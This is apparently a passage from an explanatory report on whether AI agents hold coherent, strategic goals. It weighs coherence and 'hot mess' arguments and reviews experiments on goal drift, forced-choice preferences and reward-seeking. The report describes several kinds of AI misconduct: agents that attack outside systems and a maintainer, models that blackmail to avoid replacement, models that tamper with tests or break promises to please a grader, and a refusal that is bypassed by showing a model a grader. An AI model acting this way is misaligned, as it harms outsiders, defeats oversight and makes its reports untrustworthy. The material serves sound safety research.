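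Thorstad answers with a problem he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different sheep. If there are 10 of these, 10 of the 12 final states are harmless, and the same method of counting suggests that most agents would choose to count sheep. A sensible agent would presumably notice that the 10 states are similar. But if similar states shouldn't be counted separately, the original count doesn't show much about turning off either. Shuffling rewards also doesn't show which rewards a particular training process will produce.

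This is a strong objection to the theorem, but Thorstad's case against severe misalignment is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it gave good moral reasons for refusing. When asked, Mythos 5 also recognised that its attack would harm a real person, but in separate runs it continued the attack. Moral understanding makes a system less likely to grossly misread an instruction, but does not guarantee that the system will act on that understanding.

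### Whether capable agents have to be coherent

Even if power is useful, a system whose goals keep changing may never use it for anything. One argument that advanced systems would have more stable goals comes from decision theory, where "coherent" has a narrower meaning than consistency over time and across copies. An agent is coherent in this sense if its preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility. Each outcome is assigned a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average.

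Incoherent preferences can be expensive. Suppose an agent renting a server prefers Oslo to Paris, Paris to Rome and Rome to Oslo, and will always pay $1 to switch to a location it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Oslo | $100 |
| 1 | Oslo and $1 | Rome | $99 |
| 2 | Rome and $1 | Paris | $98 |
| 3 | Paris and $1 | Oslo | $97 |

After three trades, the agent is back to the Oslo server it started with and has $3 less. After 99 trades, it has the same server and only $1 left. This is called a money pump. Some AI safety researchers argue that training strong enough to produce very capable agents would remove such obvious waste, leaving agents that behave as if they were maximising expected utility. Many readers then picture something like Omohundro's chess robot, reshaping the world to serve a single goal.

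The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that coherence alone doesn't show that an agent is directed at a goal in the worrying sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above all others. A robot that only twitches can be maximising the utility of twitching. Even the server trader could be coherent if it enjoyed moving from city to city more than it valued the money.

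*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. A utility function made up to fit a robot's past twitches predicts little about what the robot will do next, whereas one based on money predicts how an agent will respond to offers it has never seen. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim than the one Shah attacked, namely that there is some pressure toward goal-directed behavior. An agent that notices it is losing money for nothing has a reason to repair its preferences, and the repairs may make it more single-minded. But this pressure matters only where incoherence leads to losses, and few training tasks involve a money pump.

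The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputed an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argued that the theorems people cite do not prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available to it. He says no other theorem proves this either. The usual result assumes that an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, including completeness, and shows that such an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility.

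An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences might prefer a 12-month server lease to an 11-month one, but have no preference between either lease and a dataset. It could swap the longer lease for the dataset and then the dataset for the shorter lease, losing a month for nothing. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap and keep its incomplete preferences.

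Some readers thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of building a money pump. Thornley's policy seems enough to show that an agent can avoid this kind of loss without complete preferences, though the dispute is still worth having.

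Capable systems are therefore not mathematically bound to become single-minded, but companies may still push them in that direction because customers who pay for a week-long project want an agent that won't abandon it partway through. Experiments are needed to determine how far this persistence extends beyond assigned projects.

### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google, proposed the opposite relationship, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. People, for example, are the smartest animals but constantly undermine their own plans. He called this the hot mess theory and tested it with a small survey. Volunteers with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning listed 60 AI models, animals, people and organisations. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour fitted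 a single consistent goal. Within every category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and lists several weaknesses. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. They may also have rated clever creatures as incoherent because their plans are harder to understand. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people don't understand.

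He later helped to test the theory on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same questions and coding tasks many times, usually at least 30. They divided each model's error into bias, which comes from making the same mistake every time, and variance, which comes from making different ones:

*error* = *bias*² + *variance*

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It rose consistently as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. They concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

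Their measure can't support so strong a conclusion. Suppose an older model's error of 0.10 consists of 0.06 from bias and 0.04 from variance, and a newer model's error of 0.02 consists of 0.005 from bias and 0.015 from variance. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 40 to 75 per cent, although the newer model is more consistent and more accurate. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes a similar point and adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent. It also objects that the study largely rules out, by assumption, deceptive schemers that would answer test questions well on purpose.

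Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. They believe their tasks rewarded what the designers wanted, and they worry that bias would dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing. Training has already rewarded the wrong thing at least occasionally, since OpenAI found that some of its agents had earned reward for breaking into forbidden systems.

An incoherent system could also be dangerous. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* challenged the idea that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it plans more coherently. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggests asking instead how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipated this by treating effectiveness as roughly a system's total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. To use made-up figures, a system with a capability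 of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while a less coherent system with a capability of 100 that applies only 30 per cent is more effective, at 30.

### Characters and borrowed goals

Others doubt that a language model has goals of its own. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. The model learned from text by many kinds of people, and the conversation determines what kind of character it plays. On this view, an apparent wish to survive may come from stories about robots that want to survive, and may disappear when the conversation changes.

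Some test results fit this view. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 kept following the attack plan in its notes after the plan had stopped making sense, so it may have taken its goal from the notes. OpenAI's models attacked outside systems much less often when they ran with the instructions and software from the company's products.

The idea that a model only borrows its goals from a character it is playing is less reassuring when an agent keeps notes for weeks. If the notes describe a character with a plan, each new session may resume the plan, and so may other copies that share the notes. Shanahan and his co-authors themselves warned that a system acting out an instinct for survival could do real harm. After models learn from general text, developers also train them further, partly to give them a stable character. The more stable that character becomes, the less it matters to anyone the model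 attacks whether it is playing a role or has a goal of its own.

### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what people let AI systems do. They argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They distinguish a system's capability from its power. A system may be very good at planning, but it gets access to bank accounts or factories only if somebody provides it. They expect companies to try systems in minor roles first, where one that pursued its instructions in absurd ways would fail before anyone trusted it with more. They argue that monitoring, restricted access and emergency stops would limit the damage from systems that got past these trials.

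A scheming system is a problem for this view because it would behave well in minor roles to get major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that kind of deception speculative and expect developers to be able to look for it. The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence for both sides. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let the test continue, so the ordinary checks failed. But the agents got in partly by using credentials left exposed online, a kind of mistake that ordinary security can prevent. The essay mostly addresses how much a system with bad goals could accomplish, so it is less useful for predicting whether a system would form them.

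### Harm from a narrow goal

A system may not need a strategic goal to do serious harm. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to keep a rival's shop offline until Monday, whatever it takes. If the agent can't disable the shop's website, it might attack the hosting company and then the internet provider, cutting off thousands of other customers, all in service of the assigned goal. An agent strongly driven to pass a test can do similar damage, so evidence that today's models lack strategic goals would give only limited reassurance that they are safe.

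This kind of harm is usually easier to stop. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends power to only one of two towns. That could be very harmful, but people can notice and fix the problem as long as the system doesn't seek more power or resist correction. An agent with a narrow goal is harder to stop if it treats correction as an obstacle. The agent attacking the shop, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off before Monday.

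A system whose goals last only as long as its current task would have no motive to spend months behaving well to gain trust, keep a foothold in an internet provider for later use, or protect future versions of itself from retraining. A second copy given a different job by someone else would have no reason to help it. A long campaign would therefore need someone or something to keep supplying a purpose as tasks end and new ones begin.

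A person can supply much of that by assigning a longer goal. Carlsmith mentions tasks such as helping a company grow over five years, which would give an agent time to gain resources and use them. If it pursued growth without limits, it might hide its methods, resist replacement and attack competitors nobody had named as targets. It would still be serving a goal a person gave it, and the owner could end the campaign by changing that goal if the agent accepted the change.

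## Experiments on whether models hold consistent goals

Nobody has run a test long enough to show whether an agent given a five-year goal would keep it for all five years, and whether it would pick up other goals. Researchers have studied parts of the question in much shorter experiments, where they can change the goal, rerun the model and compare the results.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

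For *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic ran models as agents in simulated companies, where some chose a person to blackmail. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models under enough pressure took harmful actions to achieve their goals or keep themselves running.

A model's motive to pursue an assigned goal and its motive to avoid replacement could have different origins. Researchers supply the goal in the prompt, but a model that resists replacement even without an assigned goal may have acquired that tendency in training. To tell the motives apart, researchers have to vary the assigned goal and the threat of replacement separately, which gives four conditions.

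| Assigned goal at odds with the company's plans | Threat of replacement | What blackmail would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either motive, or both |
| Yes | No | The model is serving the goal it was given |
| No | Yes | The model acts to stay in operation even without a goal to serve |
| No | No | Something other than these two pressures is behind it |

TechTalks attributes the harmful actions to pressure, an explanation that fits the first three conditions better than the last. The third condition is the most relevant to whether a model has goals of its own. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it can't win at chess if it is off. A model without an assigned goal has no such reason to resist, but it may still be playing a character from stories about machines that fight to survive.

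The strongest objection is that the researchers created the temptation to blackmail someone. A simulated company contains only the people and secrets its designers put there, so the model picks a victim from a short list, which is very different from searching the world for one. The experiment also can't show whether a model that resisted replacement in one scenario would try to stay in operation while doing other jobs.

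The later attacks on Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer address part of the objection, because the victims were real and nobody had scripted their involvement. The agents' reasoning in those cases was mostly about finishing their assigned tasks. An assigned goal can therefore be enough to lead a model to attack an outsider, even when nothing threatens the model.

### Preferences in forced choices

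If a model had goals of its own, its preferences should be fairly consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two events at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between the two events.

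The researchers then tried to fit all of a model's answers to a single ranking with some noise. Each event gets an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the chance that the model prefers event *x* to event *y* is

*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. When these predictions match the answers well, one ranking is enough to describe them.

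The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

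Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more opposed to future changes in their values, as the theory of instrumental convergence would predict. But greater capability did not come with a stronger preference for non-coercive power, and most of the more capable models disliked outcomes that gave them coercive power. The researchers note that the models' answers do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

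They found that GPT-4o's answers seemed to imply a trade of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with a scale that included "No preference", and GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair. When the researchers removed the neutral option, the unequal ranking returned.

This is a serious objection to the claim that GPT-4o has firm views about whose life matters more. The model may still have a leaning that it doesn't show, because training may have taught it to choose "No preference" on such questions. A neutral option can hide a slight leaning that a forced choice might exaggerate. *Randomness, Not Representation* also found that models rated job applicants' cover letters differently when the prompt asked for reasons first, and sometimes when it changed the model's role from hiring manager to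 career coach.

Other models also avoid making a choice, as GPT-4o does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depended. On questions about their stated preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time.

Newer work has confirmed that models' forced choices are largely consistent, but a single ranking does not fully explain them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit it, across seven newer models and four subjects. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that the remaining inconsistencies form patterns and persist when the prompt and the order of the options stay the same. It also found that several rankings explain the choices better than one.

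These findings are compatible, since one ranking can predict most choices while a second explains many of the exceptions. But the exceptions could matter a great deal in a long campaign, because if a model sometimes acts on a different ranking, its copies may work against one another.

To count as a goal, a ranking also has to influence what a model does. The subtitle of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* refers to a "utility-behavior gap", which is probably the best reason not to treat these rankings as goals. A model may consistently rank AIs owning property above a pet parrot and never do anything to help AIs own property.

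### Consistent and scattered mistakes

Hägele and colleagues looked for consistency in models' mistakes instead of their stated preferences. They split error into bias (consistent mistakes) and variance (scattered ones). Suppose three agents each have four attempts at a job on which they should spend $100.

| Agent | Spending in four runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
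|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $130, $130, $130, $130 | $130 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 per cent |
| B | $70, $130, $70, $130 | $100 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 100 per cent |
| C | $110, $150, $110, $150 | $130 | 900 | 400 | 1,300 | 31 per cent |

A and B have the same total error, but only A overspends every time. If an agent were secretly using its jobs to buy computing power for itself, its spending would look more like A's than B's. A's pattern could also come from misreading the budget, so consistent overspending alone doesn't show that an agent has a hidden goal.

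Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty alone could have explained why errors were more scattered when reasoning was longer. To account for this, they also compared attempts at the same question. The half with longer reasoning was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were substantially more scattered.

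That comparison shows that the difficulty of the question isn't the whole explanation, but long reasoning may not be the cause either, because a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may write more while trying to recover. In support of this reading, the share of error from variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave the models a larger budget for reasoning.

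Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked one safety question, about disconnecting the model. Someone who saw only one response could have concluded that the model feared disconnection or that it didn't mind, which is a good reason to repeat any test of self-preservation many times before drawing conclusions.

Combining attempts makes a model more consistent, because averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* without changing the bias. If agent C averaged four independent plans before spending anything, its variance would fall from 400 to 100, or from 31 to 10 per cent of its error. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't average its actions in the real world, because it can't undo the first one and try again. But several copies could compare plans before one of them acts, so results for single models may understate how consistent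 a group could be.

The method needs a correct answer to measure errors against, so it can show that an agent keeps missing the target but not what other goal, if any, the agent is pursuing. A hidden goal that rarely affected a model's test answers would have little effect on either number.

### Whether an assigned goal survives a long task

Goals can also change during a single task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The available stocks served one goal or the other. The agent then received emails and news articles that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

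The main drift score compares the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal under this pressure and without it. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A firmer instruction to ignore the other goal reduced the drift significantly in every case.

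The researchers also tested whether an agent would come to treat a temporary means as a lasting goal, a change they call intrinsification. The agent's goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to make profits for a while as a step towards that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 trading quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after 16 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep profitable stocks they should have sold than to buy more of them.

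Agents may keep gathering money after it stops being useful because they are repeating their earlier behavior, rather than because an instrumental goal has become a final one. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the agent's earlier replies with random strings, the agents drifted more. The researchers concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of what they have already done, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

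These models are now old. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer ones and found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, except in GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the fund experiments.

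In another version, the researchers rewrote the agent's standing instructions halfway through, changing its goal from profits to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on usually did. The agents that failed to switch were still following the goal people had given them earlier, but to an observer who arrived after the change, they would have appeared to be disobeying their instructions and pursuing profits for reasons of their own.

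The same problem could arise in a real investigation. OpenAI's test agents left notes for their successors, and in AISI's replays, Mythos 5 received a summary that included its attack plan. If an agent pursues something that its current prompt doesn't mention, investigators need to read everything it inherited before deciding that the goal is its own.

Models also fail in other ways during very long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made money in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to the model's context window filling up. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent working in a team can put its own role ahead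 of the team's task. For example, an agent that checks answers may prevent the team from finishing by accepting only answers that are beyond doubt.

Arike and colleagues acknowledge that all the goals in the trading experiments came from prompts, so the results show how well models stick to assigned goals and are weaker evidence about goals acquired in training. A model that keeps its assigned goal under pressure is more useful to its owner, but the same persistence could make a deceptive model more dangerous. Menon and colleagues point out that current agents are poor at pursuing goals over long periods, which limits the danger from deceptive ones.

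### Learning to please the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. It would behave the same way in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly preferred,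 the researchers counted this as evidence of reward-seeking.

The documents had to describe authorities with conflicting wishes because, in early trials, models given only one authority's wishes inferred that the others agreed. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given a document about an invented European law on code style and inferred that the leadership must support the law.

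The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one training run, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later ones probably hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents.

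A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete its work. The documents always described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
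|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The 9 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the late version mostly kept its promise when it believed leadership wanted the task done at any cost. Its honesty also depended on the grader. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late version recalled that leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure, worked out that the grader would still fail it if the tests failed, and broke the promise.

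The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research had trained versions of two open models on programming tasks until they tampered with the tests that scored them. After this training, the average shift in the grader's favour in one coding test rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats they had learned, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than those specific cheats.

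The main weakness of the o3 result is that it comes from a single training run. The tasks were also mostly short programming tasks, unlike a campaign lasting weeks. Training a model on false documents might change more than its beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues did not check broadly for this. The model they tested also had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the o3 that customers used.

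### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If pleasing the grader is a general habit, the variety of tasks in training could affect how easily a model learns it. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. With 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the best method for each, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only 10. A habit of working out what the grader checks could help with every task, so the model could practise it in all 10,000 attempts either way.

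*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. In it, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if an AI rarely reasons that way at the start. The rarer this reasoning is at first, the more variety is needed.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how traits spread in training with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation for the change in a trait's average level is

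change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. The covariance between this trait and reward is 0.05. Dividing that by the overall average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the trait's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The trait can spread without causing the higher reward if it happens to accompany something that does. In a small artificial example, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that traits became more common when they went with higher reward and rarer when they went with lower reward, as the equation predicts.

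However, training on varied tasks also favours arithmetic, careful reading, checking one's work and honestly trying to do what the user asked, because these help with many kinds of task too. Reward-seeking beats honest effort only where the grader rewards something the user didn't want, such as tampering with the tests. Developers who add varied tasks with reliable graders may mostly get a more competent model. The theory is most worrying when the added tasks are impossible or poorly scored, as many of the ExploitGym tasks were.

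### Whether reward-seeking could direct a campaign

Reward-seeking meets part of the definition of a strategic goal. Developers don't ask a model to satisfy its grader at the expense of its users. The late version of o3 favored the grader in several settings, so the tendency can persist across tasks and guide a model's choices.

A reward-seeking model's goal changes with each grader. A high score on one programming test doesn't raise its score on the next, so a model that cares only about its current score has no reason to prepare for later tests. Its efforts on different tests would be similar but separate. Højmark and colleagues also warn that reward-seeking can depend on the setting, and that a model may think about graders when programming but not in ordinary conversation.

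This reward-seeking habit could become a plan if a grader scored the results of a very long project, which would give the model a reason to prepare months ahead. It could also become one if the model sought reward to serve a further goal. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification or gain influence later, which would be a schemer in Carlsmith's sense. Their test can't tell the two apart, since both follow the grader while they are being graded. Their behavior would differ once the grader no longer had any power over them, but the experiments did not create that situation.

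Even the simpler kind of reward-seeker can run a campaign within one task, as OpenAI's agents did for several days. It would fairly predictably target whoever held the answers, ran the scoring or controlled the computers involved, and would have little reason to attack a hospital or a shoe shop unrelated to its score. Højmark and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, it might try to take over the process that assigns the reward. It could then need to keep control of that process, which is much closer to a lasting strategic aim.

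According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, after the Hugging Face attack Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. This "Hacker Opus" cheated in many graded tasks, including a simulation of the conditions that had led OpenAI's agents to attack. But on safety tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet.

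The model stopped refusing when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. This fits a narrow habit of pursuing scores better than a hidden ambition to escape, because a model that wanted to escape would not need a score as a reason. But an attacker can write a prompt about grading as easily as a researcher can. A criminal might tell such an agent that it will pass only if a certain bank's records reach a certain server. The criminal would then have chosen the target, even though the agent pursued the score because of its training.
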